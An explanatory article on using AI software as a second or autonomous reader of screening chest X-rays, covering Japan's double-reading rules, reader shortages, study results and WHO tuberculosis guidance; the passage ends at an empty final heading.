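# AI as the second reader of screening chest radiographs

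## Chest radiograph screening and what a second read is

A chest radiograph is a single X-ray of the chest. Health services in several countries use it to screen people who feel well, usually for tuberculosis and in a few places for lung cancer. A reader, usually a doctor, looks at each image and decides whether to recall the person for further tests. Because one reader misses disease that another sees, some programmes use double reading, in which two readers interpret the same image and a stated rule combines their verdicts. Software can now mark suspicious areas on these images, and doctors, manufacturers and officials in Japan are arguing over whether it could do one of the two reads. An AI reader is software whose verdict counts as a read, as opposed to software that only advises a person.

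### What the picture shows and hides

X-rays pass easily through air, less easily through soft tissue and least easily through bone, so healthy lung appears dark and the heart and ribs appear pale. A tumour or a patch of tuberculosis puts tissue where air should be, and shows as a pale spot or haze. According to the Japan Society of Ningen Dock, a society of clinics that offer comprehensive private check-ups, one exposure covers the lungs, the chest wall, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs, which holds the heart and great vessels) and parts of the neck and abdomen.

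A chest radiograph projects everything between the X-ray tube and the detector onto one flat image, so a small nodule can be hidden by a rib, a collarbone, the heart, the dome of the diaphragm or the vessels at the root of the lung. Under Tokyo's technical rules for lung cancer screening, 東京都保健医療局's *東京都肺がん検診の精度管理のための技術的指針* (2026), a film qualifies only if the lung vessels remain visible through the shadows of the heart and diaphragm. Good technique does not make every lesion easy to see. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist grade 1,847 Japanese screening films on which doctors had suspected lung cancer. The lesion was "subtle" or "very subtle" on 43% of them, and that figure leaves out lesions nobody noticed. Computed tomography (CT) avoids the overlap by building cross-sections, but it uses more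 radiation and produces more false alarms.

### Who has the test

Japan has several legal bases for chest radiograph screening. The Industrial Safety and Health Act makes a chest film part of the regular check-up at work. A government panel reviewed that check-up in 2025 and kept the film as a screen for tuberculosis and other respiratory disease, according to *「労働安全衛生法に基づく一般健康診断の検査項目等に関する検討会」の報告書が公表されました* (2026), a summary from the community medicine association JADECOM. Municipalities separately offer lung cancer screening, with a yearly film from the age of 40. In Tokyo, people aged 65 and over need only one exposure, because readers also check for cancer on the films from the periodic check-ups that the infectious disease law requires.

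Japan's National Cancer Center still gives the yearly chest radiograph its highest grade for ages 40 to 79, regardless of smoking history. Its guideline announcement, 国立がん研究センター's *科学的根拠に基づくわが国の肺がん検診を提言* (2025), gives low-dose CT the same grade only for heavy smokers aged 50 to 74. It advises against CT in public programmes for everyone else, so the radiograph remains the recommended test for most Japanese adults.

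Much of the former Soviet Union has a parallel screening tradition called fluorography. The word once meant photographing the image on a fluorescent screen onto film 7 or 10 centimetres square. *Rationale and Purpose* (Smelov, Trusova and colleagues, 2022) describes the system in Belarus, which now uses digital radiography but has kept the name. The programme screens adults every three years until 39 and every two years from 40. Every year it screens people with HIV or diabetes, contacts of tuberculosis patients, health workers, school staff, hairdressers, taxi drivers and all students from 17. This came to 4 to 6 million films a year in a country of about 9.5 million people. The World Bank estimated that the programme costs $11 million a year and finds about 12% of the country's tuberculosis. The World Health Organization has repeatedly advised Belarus to screen high-risk groups instead.

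Smelov and colleagues also point out that international randomised trials of chest X-ray screening have shown no reduction in deaths. Four Japanese case–control studies did suggest fewer lung cancer deaths, but they date from the 1990s, when more people smoked and treatment was worse. This dispute matters for second reads because a better reading of the film finds more disease, but the evidence that finding it on a film saves lives is weak.

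### Counting right and wrong calls

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 50 of them have the disease, so the prevalence (the share who have it) is 0.5%. Suppose also that the reader catches 80% of the people with the disease and clears 96% of those without it. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called positive | 40 | 398 | 438 |
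| Called negative | 10 | 9,552 | 9,562 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the reader calls positive, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the reader calls negative, here 9,552 of 9,950, or 96%. The recall rate is 438 in 10,000, or about 4.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of people called positive who have the disease, here 40 of 438, or 9%. Even with 96% specificity, then, about ten of every eleven people recalled are healthy.

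The share of positive calls that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. In a clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, 69% of the same reader's positive calls are correct. With 5 ill people in 10,000, only 1% are. Many studies test readers on a set of films in which half show cancer, which makes this share much higher than it would be in screening.

Programmes can count recalls and confirmed cases, and Tokyo's rules require screening providers to track the recall rate and the positive predictive value. The ten missed people are much harder to count because people with a negative screen aren't sent for a CT scan, so sensitivity is hard to estimate from routine screening data. Doctors diagnose some of the missed cancers between screening rounds, and these are called interval cancers. Others are found at the next round or never.

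### Two verdicts, one result

Double reading dates back to the mass tuberculosis surveys of the 1940s, and the term covers several procedures. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes the main ones. Under the OR rule, the combined result is positive if either reader calls the image positive. This keeps every true positive found by either reader, but also every false positive. In consensus reading, the two readers look at the image together, or discuss it, until they agree. In arbitration, disagreements go to another human reader, who either knows what the dispute is about or reads the image blind and casts a deciding vote.

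How two reads are combined affects sensitivity and specificity. In a Dutch experiment with 100 chest films that Geijer and Geijer tabulate, single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. Two independent reads raised sensitivity to 46% but lowered specificity to 87%. Two readers working together had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 92%, hardly different from a single reader.

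Programmes also differ on whether the second reader sees the first reader's findings. A Japanese manual for stomach X-rays describes a "closed" method, in which each reader decides without the other's findings, and an "open" method, in which the second reader consults the first reader's findings and then decides the final result. The manual leaves the choice to each screening centre. Closed reading keeps one reader's mistakes from influencing the other, which is most of the reason for having two readers. Open reading lets the second reader check a spot the first one noticed, but also makes it easy to accept a mistaken "normal" result.

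厚生労働省's *二重読影に関する規定について* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's health ministry, dates the double-reading requirement for chest films to 1992. The current wording, which the slides quote, requires two or more doctors to read each film, either at the same time or independently, and one of them must have sufficient experience. Under the profession's handbook, the first reader need only attend a case conference or reading course once a year. The second must also have three years of lung screening experience, or five years as a radiologist, chest physician or chest surgeon. The guideline governs municipal screening and is only a reference for workplace cancer screening, though some providers read every chest film the same way.

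The procedure after a disagreement varies more than the rule suggests. In Tokyo, if either reader thinks a film needs follow-up, a committee, the same two doctors or the senior of the two compares it with the person's earlier films before the final decision. In a specimen table in the ministry's slides, the second reader's verdict prevails in every disagreement, including one where only the first reader suspected cancer. At the Ishikawa Health Service Association, where Yoshida and colleagues gathered their films, one of 13 screening physicians read first and a specialist read second for about 70% of examinations, while two specialists read the rest independently. These details matter a good deal when software is one of the readers, because a first reader of any kind can flag a film but not decide the result where the second reader's verdict prevails.

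The second read has a different purpose in Belarus, where radiologists from the tuberculosis service re-read only the films that already look suspicious. It can therefore correct false alarms but not find cases that the first reader passed as normal.

### How software reaches a verdict

A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values, one for each point. A deep-learning network passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. Developers train the network on many films with known answers rather than writing rules for what a tumour looks like. Training adjusts millions of internal weights, a little at a time, to bring the network's outputs closer to those answers. The trained network then gives a new film a score, often between 0 and 1, either for the whole image or for each region. A film that scores 0.3 is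 rated more suspicious than one that scores 0.2, but it does not necessarily have a 30% chance of showing disease.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software calls an image positive. With a lower threshold, the software finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. Making the software better at telling sick people from healthy ones requires a better network, not a different threshold.

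Many products also mark the location of a suspicious area with a coloured heat map or a box. Yoshida and colleagues tested three research programs that draw boxes, all from the Tokyo company LPIXEL, which balance sensitivity and false alarms differently. Software A detects lung nodules, with an emphasis on sensitivity. Software B is a version of A retrained to raise fewer false alarms. Software C detects a wider range of lung shadows. On films that two doctors had already flagged for suspected cancer, A found 65.8% of the lesions, B 62.5% and C 77.3%. Per 10,000 normal films, A drew about 810 false marks, B 650 and C 1,470. Although these are separately trained networks rather than one network at three thresholds, a buyer choosing among them faces a similar trade-off between finding more lesions and getting fewer false marks.

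A box also doesn't show whether the shadow is an old scar or a growing tumour, and the three programs had no access to earlier films, which the doctors could consult. The study counted a detection as correct only if the centre of the radiologist's box fell inside the software's box, so a mark on the wrong lung did not count. A screening programme that uses software as a reader needs a rule to turn boxes into a result, and the simplest is that any box makes the film positive.

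### Four jobs for the software

In substitution, software replaces one of two human readers. 内閣府's *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第９回）議事録* (2026), the minutes of a Cabinet Office working group on deregulation, include a typical design presented by a radiologist at Dai Nippon Printing. One doctor reads the film and the software analyses it independently. If the software marks nothing, the doctor's result is issued; otherwise, a doctor or a committee looks again. At the same meeting, an association of AI device makers asked for the national guideline to be amended so that one experienced doctor with approved software would suffice. The health ministry answered that, for now, one doctor plus AI cannot replace two doctors, because judgement and responsibility rest with a doctor.

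In a post-report check, the software compares the image with a finished human report and flags findings that the report does not mention. This requires both a detector and a way to extract from the report what the reader did and did not notice. In a similar arrangement at some Japanese centres, two doctors read the image, the software runs afterwards, and a further read follows where necessary. Such a check may catch a missed finding, but it does not reduce the number of human reads.

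Autonomous reading means that software issues the result for some images and no person reads them. The device makers want this as a later stage, with doctors seeing only the films that the software has marked. The ministry's draft proposes nearly the opposite, modelled on the bowel cancer test, in which a machine measures blood in a stool sample and a doctor acts on the result. Doctors would not read marked films, and a doctor would decide on further tests from the software's output. Two doctors would still read each unmarked film. Under the device makers' plan, no doctor would see a cancer that the software overlooked. The ministry's draft guards against that, but the software's false alarms would get less human scrutiny before somebody orders a CT scan.

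The form of AI use that Japan permits today is assisted reading, in which one person reads the film with the software's marks in view and alone decides the result. In a double-reading programme, each of the two doctors may work this way. The Tochigi public health service has used assisted reading since October 2022. Its doctors first look at the film without the marks, to avoid preconceptions, and then view the marked version before recording a result.

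Regulators and manufacturers call a product a "second reader" if its marks appear after the doctor's unaided look, and a "concurrent reader" if they are there from the start. Both are forms of assisted reading, and neither supplies a second read. This distinction matters when interpreting a test by Yokohama City University, which compared "one doctor plus AI" with two doctors on 310 films, half of them with lung cancer, to support a change in the double-reading rule. In the AI arm, a doctor scores the film, looks at the software's boxes or heat map, and then gives a final score. Because the software gives no separate verdict, a good result would favour one assisted doctor over two unassisted ones, which is a different claim from software being able to serve as the second reader.

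## The case for a machine second reader

People who want software to do one of the two reads independently argue roughly as follows. A single reader misses disease, and a second reader finds some of what the first missed, which is why some programmes pay for two. Trained readers are scarce and getting scarcer, while software can read any number of films at little extra cost. A person would still look at every film, so nobody's result would rest on a machine alone.

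Some of these premises are much better supported than others. The conclusion also covers two different proposals: replacing one reader with software in programmes that now have two, and adding software where only one person reads.

### What a second read is worth

The safest premise is that single readers miss things. Yoshida and colleagues found that first readers in Ishikawa caught 59% of the lesions that the two-doctor system flagged. A doctor at a 391-bed regional hospital, writing in the radiology magazine INNERVISION (2026), attributes such misses partly to tiredness and habit. The hospital handles about 6,000 health-check readings a year, nearly all of them normal, and even an experienced specialist can miss the rare abnormal film after hours of reading. Yoshida and colleagues expect the problem to grow because medical training has shifted towards CT and other advanced imaging, leaving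 less time for the plain chest film.

Slides on double reading from Japan's health ministry list four cases between 2010 and 2025 in which somebody passed an X-ray as normal and an abnormality was later found. Officials mentioned these cases when they asked whether every film still needs two readers. The cases come from a national collection of reported medical accidents, and a screening reader who overlooks a faint nodule may never learn of the mistake, so the count reflects how often misses are reported more than how often they happen.

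The number of missed cancers that a second reader catches is less certain. The small Dutch experiment found a gain, but also more false alarms. Japan has required two readers for over thirty years without stating how many missed cancers the rule should prevent. The minutes of the Cabinet Office working group show that a committee member pressed officials on this in February 2026, and they answered that the rule exists to prevent missed cancers. The member replied that somebody has to put a number on that, because otherwise nobody can show that a replacement is no worse.

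In July 2026 the Cabinet adopted *規制改革実施計画* (2026), a regulatory reform plan that requires the ministry to consider letting one doctor read screening X-rays of the chest, stomach and breast. The ministry is to start in 2026 and reach a conclusion in 2027. It must also decide whether to use municipal records to count how often the two readers disagree and how many of the disputed cases turned out to be cancer.

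If the second human read finds very little, the ministry could drop it without replacing it. If it finds a lot, software would have to meet a higher standard. Either result would complicate the case for a machine second reader.

### How short of readers the programmes are

*胸部X線画像AI診断支援システム導入事例* (2026), a presentation by the Tochigi public health service (栃木県保健衛生事業団), reports that the service screened the chests of 141,798 people in the 2014 fiscal year and had 14 doctors to read the films. In 2023 it screened 164,205 people with 12 doctors. Every film gets two reads, so the load rose from about 20,300 reads per doctor a year to about 27,400, or more than 500 a week.

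The rise was uneven. The load passed 30,000 films per reader in 2017, when the service was down to ten readers, then fell as it recruited more. But the service lost one doctor in 2025 and expected to lose another in 2026, which would bring it back to ten. At the 2023 volume, each would have about 32,800 films to read.

Remote reading helps less than one might expect. Tochigi mails films on USB sticks to doctors who live too far away to come in. The sticks don't have room for earlier films, so these doctors read without the comparison that often shows whether a shadow is new.

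In Ishikawa, by contrast, the shortage is of second readers. The screening service took roughly 116,000 films a year between 2018 and 2020. It had 13 first readers but only two second readers, specialists with 20 and 40 years' experience. A programme like that could carry on after losing several first readers, but losing one of the specialists would be far more serious.

National figures support the same conclusion, though less directly. Radiologists made up about 2% of Japanese doctors in 2019. The Cabinet's plan also repeats a claim that each of them reads about three times as many examinations as a radiologist in Europe or America. A radiologist at Dai Nippon Printing told the working group that the number of CT and MRI examinations had grown by 18% in five years, while the number of radiologists had grown by less than 5%. Demand for screening may grow too. The government wants 60% of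 eligible people to attend, up from about 50% now, and reaching that target would mean about a fifth more films if the population stayed the same.

These numbers show that radiologists are busy, but the growth is in CT and MRI, and many of the doctors who read screening chest films are not radiologists. Yokohama City University reasonably argues that radiologists who spend less time on plain films have more time for complex scans, teaching and research. The benefit therefore depends on whose reading time the software frees.

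In Belarus, by contrast, the screening programme X-rayed 72% to 87% of the population each year between 1995 and 2017, according to Smelov and colleagues, and only suspicious films get a second read. Reading every film twice would take 4 to 6 million extra reads a year, which software could supply. But if the software wrongly marked one film in 20, someone would have to recheck 200,000 to 300,000 films a year. Screening fewer people, as the World Health Organization advises, would save readers' time without any software.

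### What the software costs

A machine can easily read fast enough to serve as second reader. Tochigi's software takes 20 seconds per image, so one copy running day and night could read the service's 164,205 films in 38 days. A second copy would halve that time, and adding one would be quicker than recruiting a second doctor.

The financial cost of the reads is harder to judge. LPIXEL (エルピクセル) led a publicly funded project on this question, and in its summary of the results, *胸部X線診断支援AIによる読影効率向上効果に関する研究* (2026), the company begins by acknowledging that hospitals lack evidence that the software pays for itself. In the project, doctors read films with and without the software's help. In a set where about 20% of cases had disease, the software raised sensitivity by 7.8 percentage points. In a set where about 3% did, which is closer to screening, it cut reading time by 9.6%. LPIXEL infers from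 these results that hospitals could earn more, particularly where reading takes up much of the doctors' day.

Saving a tenth of the reading time is useful, but every doctor in that test still read every film. The financial case for a machine second reader depends mostly on removing one of the human reads, which the LPIXEL project did not test. The Yokohama study tests this by checking whether one doctor with software misses more cancers than two doctors. Its researchers expect the assisted doctor's reading time to rise slightly, so any saving would have to come from dropping the second doctor.

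The software also adds work, because each film it marks goes to another doctor. In 2023 it marked the films of 12,680 people in Tochigi's municipal lung cancer screening, 16.1% of those who attended. The service told the working group that its workload had gone up.

### Replacing a reader or adding one

The number of human reads depends on how many people read the films now and whether the software replaces one of them.

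| Who reads now | What the software does | Human reads per film afterwards | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Replaces one | One, plus re-reads of marked films | Less reading |
| Two people | Joins them | Two, plus re-reads of marked films | Fewer misses |
| One person | Joins that person | One, plus re-reads of marked films | Fewer misses |

Only replacing a human reader with software reduces the number of human reads, so a shortage of readers supports this proposal most directly. The device makers' speaker at the working group, who works for LPIXEL, accepted this, saying that adding software to two doctors saves them no reading and only adds cost. In the speaker's view, the software becomes worth its cost only once it can take over the first read.

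The benefit depends, though, on which doctor the software replaces. The makers' proposed wording would keep one doctor with sufficient experience on every film. In Ishikawa, that would relieve the 13 first readers but not the two specialists. The specialists would also be the obvious people to sort out the software's false marks, so the scarcest readers could have more work. Tochigi has more to gain from dropping either read, because its whole pool of readers is shrinking.

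Where one person reads alone, the shortage supports the proposal less strongly. It helps explain why there is no second reader, and software could do a read that no person would have done. A physician on the committee gave the example, from outside screening, of a junior doctor alone in an emergency department at night or a general doctor on a remote island. Software there doesn't have to match a specialist radiologist to be useful, but it won't shorten the doctor's queue.

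The two proposals therefore have to meet different standards. Software that joins a lone reader needs to find some disease that the reader misses without raising too many false alarms, while software that replaces a reader has to make up for everything that person would have found.

Another committee member, who runs clinical services, suggested a way to make the second bar easier to meet. Japan's formal requirements for a first reader are light, so the member asked whether software should have to beat the expert, or whether matching the first reader might be enough. Yoshida and colleagues also compared software with first readers, and all three of their programs found more of the flagged lesions than those readers had. This is probably the best argument for substitution in its present form, but it works only if the software replaces the less experienced reader, which brings back the problem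 of the overworked specialist.

Tochigi asked the government to define the standard that software must meet to read chest films, since none exists. It suggested Japan's examination for doctors who read mammograms as a possible model. First readers must score at least 85% on both sensitivity and specificity, while second readers need 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The device makers want no certification beyond the approval already required for sale.

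A doctor on the committee doubted that more data could settle the standard. Software can reach 100% sensitivity if there is no limit on how many healthy people it flags, so someone has to choose how many false alarms are acceptable. The doctor called this choice a matter of philosophy and wanted it made before the data came in. That seems right, and it applies equally to two human readers, for whom Japan has never made the choice explicit.

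### A person still sees every film

The proposal sounds safe mainly because a doctor still examines every film, even if the software breaks down or overlooks a tumour. But in those cases the patient is protected by only one reader, and the case for a second reader rests on the premise that one is not enough.

Tochigi's software looks for lung nodules between 5 and 30 millimetres across. Tochigi's human readers also grade films for active tuberculosis, other lung disease, heart disease and tumours of the chest wall or mediastinum. If software replaced one of these readers, nodules would still get two reads, but most other disease would get only one.

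Of the 164,205 people the service screened in 2023, 70,957 (43%) came for workplace tuberculosis screening. The product can also look for the hazier shadows that infections such as tuberculosis often cause, but Tochigi leaves that function off because it produced so many false marks that the extra reading became a burden. The service might accept a second read without that function for its cancer screening, but for tuberculosis it would need different software or two doctors.

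When software is added to a single reader, the same limits matter less, because a doctor still reads the radiograph. The remaining worry is that the doctor might read it less carefully once software is also used to check it.

### From "secondary reads" to a Cabinet decision

In the early days of deep learning on chest films, Rubin, Sanghavi and colleagues (2018) trained networks on 473,064 hospital films for *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays*. The team, at the research arm of the electronics company Philips, suggested that software could provide "secondary reads" so that radiologists would not miss important findings. It separately proposed software for regions with few radiologists. It did not suggest that the secondary read could replace anyone.

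The networks were far from ready for the job. Rubin and colleagues measured how well the networks ranked films with a finding above films without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version for standard upright films, which also used a side view, averaged 0.72 across all categories. It scored 0.57 for nodules, the finding that matters most in lung cancer screening.

In 2021 Japan approved Fujifilm software that marks nodules, hazy shadows and collapsed lung. Breast screening, meanwhile, became the main setting for testing software as a replacement for a human reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of thirteen publications, describes three broad designs: software that acts as an independent second reader, software that decides how many people read an image, and software that only marks the image. In *Impact of using artificial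 intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), Warren, Venton and colleagues from British hospitals, Imperial College London and Google studied the second-reader design, including arbitration.

In June 2025, a group of Japanese legislators asked for double reading with AI in cancer screening, citing doctors' workload and uneven quality. The proposal was on the agenda of the government's regulatory reform council by December, and the Cabinet's plan followed seven months later. Supporters now include Tochigi's screening service, the device makers, and radiologists in Yokohama and Ishikawa. An Osaka University radiologist, speaking mainly about CT screening, suggested a more cautious version to the working group, in which one doctor would read with high-performing software, perhaps with a second doctor for a final check, and the change would start gradually with people who attend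 every year. The INNERVISION doctor's view is closer to the 2018 idea. He or she wants AI as a "second eye" against misses, not a replacement for the doctor's judgement.

One company, LPIXEL, appears throughout this evidence. It made the software that Tochigi and the INNERVISION hospital use and the programs that Yoshida and colleagues tested. Its staff co-wrote that study, it led the project on reading times, and it supplied the device makers' speaker. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they mean that several apparently separate sources describe one manufacturer's products, and that a buyer of a different product has less evidence to go on.

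### Programmes that count software as a reader

Under the national guideline, municipal programmes in Japan cannot currently count software as one of their two chest radiograph readers. A ministry official told the working group that the Medical Practitioners' Act does not require double reading. The requirement comes from the ministry's own guidance, so the ministry could relax it without going to parliament. Officials would still insist that a doctor make the final decision.

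Speakers at the meeting mentioned autonomous reading abroad, but none named a foreign chest programme that counts software as one of two readers. The Yokohama team said there were no foreign studies comparing two doctors with one doctor plus AI on chest films, because other countries do not screen with them. That reason is wrong, since Belarus does, but the studies may still be lacking. Yoshida and colleagues also knew of no earlier study on replacing one of the two readers in chest screening.

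Tochigi's rules come close to making the software a second reader, although it is used alongside two doctors instead of replacing one. Both doctors read each film independently with the software's help. If either thinks the person needs further tests, a third reader compares the film with earlier ones and decides. The same happens if the software has marked anything, even when both doctors called the film normal. The software therefore cannot decide a result, but its mark is enough to send a film to the third reader, which is as much as some human first readers can do.

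The service introduced the software to catch the occasional missed cancer. It did not expect its overall figures to change, and they have not changed noticeably. Municipal screening found 64 cancers in 2023, the first full year with the software, and between 41 and 67 in each of the four years before. With numbers that small, a few extra cancers a year would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

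Tochigi now wants software to take over one of the two reads, and thinks screening should go in that direction. It also told the government that it could not replace a doctor with software until it saw solid evidence.

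## The case for letting software read some films alone

If software took over one of Tochigi's two reads, a doctor would still look at every film. Some radiologists, manufacturers and public health officials think this is the wrong use of the software. They would let it issue some results alone, either by clearing films it classifies as normal with high confidence or by deciding who gets a further test.

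Where screening programmes have human readers, those readers complain about the number of films. Replacing one of two readers with software can at most halve the human reading, and what remains grows with every extra person screened. Most of that work is confirming that healthy people are healthy. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), Dutch researchers argue that software able to rule out any relevant abnormality on a film could spare radiologists from reading it. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for the UK, citing an estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

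A programme with no human readers can't use software as a second reader, because nobody does the first read. Either the software reads the films alone or they go unread.

A lack of readers is a much stronger argument for letting software read some films alone than a high volume of films is. If software clears 40% of films, people still read the other 60%, so their workload still grows with volume unless software decides every case. In a programme where two people read each film, software would have to clear half of the films to save as many reads as replacing one reader would, ignoring re-reads.

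### How software clears a normal film

Users of software that clears films set its threshold very low, so that even a faint sign of disease sends a film to a person. Researchers choose the threshold by setting a target, such as sending 99% of abnormal films to a person, and finding the highest threshold that meets it on films experts have already labelled. Specificity is then the share of normal films that the software clears. The programme accepts that it will miss the abnormal films that score below the threshold.

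*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested this on past films from 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three chest radiologists labelled every film and judged 1,100 abnormal. A commercial program marked 1,090 of those for human reading, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It missed one of the 617 films with critical findings. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal films, which was 28% of the normal films but only 7.8% of all the films.

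The hospitals' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones. This comparison makes the software look better than it should, because the software reached its sensitivity by calling 309 normal films abnormal. A busy radiologist may also leave an old, harmless scar out of a report, which would lower the reports' measured sensitivity. Because the labels came from the films themselves, a film with a tumour that no radiologist could see would be labelled normal.

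Of the 130 films the software cleared as normal, ten (one in 13) were abnormal. The proportion was this high, despite the software's 99.1% sensitivity, because most of these hospital patients were ill.

Plesner's group then measured the trade-off in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), with 1,961 Danish patients. At 99.9% sensitivity the software cleared 179 normal films and missed about one abnormal film. At 99% it cleared 344 and missed about 12, and at 98% it cleared 385 and missed about 25. Lowering sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% therefore cleared about 15 more normal films for each extra miss, while lowering it further to 98% cleared only three or four more per extra miss.

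The kind of miss also matters. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' reports, 87.2%, it missed 27 critical findings, while the reports missed 14. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*, Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists considering the patient's circumstances when they read a film, which the software does not do. At sensitivities of 95.4% or more, the software made no more critical misses than the reports did, so the problem depends on the threshold. Radiologists might also lose some of their advantage in screening because the people screened have no symptoms, though earlier films would still be available.

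Part of the difference between the two Danish studies comes from how they defined "normal". In the 2023 study, a film showing an old, stable change did not count as normal, while the 2024 team classed a list of minor findings as "unremarkable". Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to settle a definition before anyone uses such software. The definition would matter a lot in Japanese municipal screening, where many people are old enough to have scars.

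### From hospital patients to screening

Screening should suit this method better because most of the films are normal. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of the method in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. The table lists six of those studies, and its last column is calculated from the review's counts. "Share cleared" includes films that the software cleared wrongly.

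| Setting | Films | Share cleared | Abnormal films caught | Cleared films that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (2023) | 1,529 | 8.5% | 99.1% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 97.6% | 1 in 20 |
| Korean health check-ups | 5,887 | 42.9% | 97.2% | 1 in 140 |
| Moscow check-ups | 575,549 | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,100 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 96.2% | 1 in 1,250 |
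| Several sites in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1 in 1,000 |

The Indian row shows the risk of judging such software by how much work it removes. The software there cleared nearly all the films and missed a third of the abnormal ones. Yet its cleared films appear about as likely to be normal as Moscow's, because so few people in the Indian sample had anything wrong with them.

Only the Moscow and Singapore studies were prospective: researchers ran the software on films as they arrived instead of on an archive. In Singapore, one in 20 of the films the software cleared was abnormal, which few screening programmes would accept, though radiologists still approved the reports. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a separate pilot at a Singapore polyclinic, where radiologists also kept reporting. The organisers lowered the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to reduce misses,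 but about one in 11 films below the new threshold was still abnormal.

The Moscow figures look too good. According to the review, the software sent no normal films to radiologists. The review also reports that 45% of a general population had abnormal films, although it gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that someone counted every film sent to radiologists as abnormal. If so, the false-alarm rate is unknown and the 99.9% figure is too high, though the count of 290 misses could still be right. The Moscow team reported that costs fell by 43.7% over five months.

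Vasilev, who led both the Moscow study and the review, works for the city's health department. The reviewers call the software ready for clinical practice, but that seems too strong, because they also rate the certainty of the evidence as low, and five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias.

The review also suggests having two independent programs read each film and sending it to a person if either flags it. This is double reading under the OR rule, with programs as both readers. The reviewers expect it to keep most of the savings, at 40.4%, and to eliminate clinically significant errors, but it would eliminate those errors only if the two programs never missed the same lesion.

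### Films that nobody would read

In its tuberculosis screening guideline, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) says programmes may use software "in place of human readers" for digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how the expert panel reached its conclusion. The panel reviewed three products in three independent evaluations, without knowing the brands. It compared each product's specificity, at a threshold that caught 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, with the accuracy of human readers. Results varied widely for both the software and the readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. It added that many clinics have no radiologist and leave films to general practitioners or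 other staff, who may read them less accurately than the readers in the evaluations.

WHO's recommendation covers only tuberculosis of the lungs on frontal digital films. WHO acknowledged that the software would not detect other lung disease, so someone with a tumour could go home with a negative result.

WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses. The main change has been in the choice of products. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO approved the six in June 2025 after an independent assessment, but still did not recommend the software for children under 15. In 2026 WHO opened a pilot of its quality assessment scheme to such software, and its *Prequalification of Medical Devices* again describes the intended use as replacing human readers.

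A programme in Delhi's slums X-rayed 168,568 people at 3,566 temporary camps between July 2025 and March 2026, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). At Tochigi's pace, reading those films once would have kept about eight doctors busy for all nine months. The software flagged 18,377 people for a sputum test, in which a laboratory looks for the bacterium's genetic material in coughed-up mucus. Of these, 16,866 completed the test and 877 had tuberculosis.

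In Lesotho and South Africa, the TB TRIAGE+ trial used a software score to decide which of 20,023 adults should have a sputum test. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) puts the cost at $20 per person screened and $5,454 per case found. Nearly half of the people with confirmed tuberculosis had none of its four main symptoms, so a health worker asking about symptoms would have missed them. The software alone found 69 of the 73 cases in the main analysis, and a version that added a blood test for some people found 60. The 73 include only cases that at least one of the two methods caught, so 69 of 73 is not the software's sensitivity. The trial also did not compare the software with human readers.

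### Why the sputum test makes errors cheaper

About 19 of every 20 people who completed the sputum test in Delhi did not have tuberculosis. For most of them, the software's false alarm meant some worry and having to give a sputum sample. WHO calls for confirmatory testing before anyone starts treatment, so a false alarm should not lead to unnecessary treatment.

A tuberculosis screening programme can set a low threshold for flagging films because laboratory tests can then identify which of the flagged people have the disease. Lung cancer screening has no equivalent test. A suspicious film leads to a CT scan and, if the scan shows a nodule, to months of repeat scans or a needle biopsy of the lung. A cancer programme therefore has to keep false alarms down by setting a higher threshold, which means it misses more cancers.

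How low to set the threshold depends on how many tests the laboratory can run. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Manila that began with a threshold of 25 because it matched the 35% referral rate of the on-site radiologists. Staff later raised it to 28 and then to 32. The last change cut referrals from 32.6% of people screened to under 25%, while the share found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. For every 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer tests and seven fewer cases found, though the people screened before and after the change may have differed.

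The sputum test corrects only false alarms. Someone the software wrongly passes as healthy gets no test and may infect others before falling ill. This risk is tolerable because the alternative in many of these places is no screening.

### Which products may work alone

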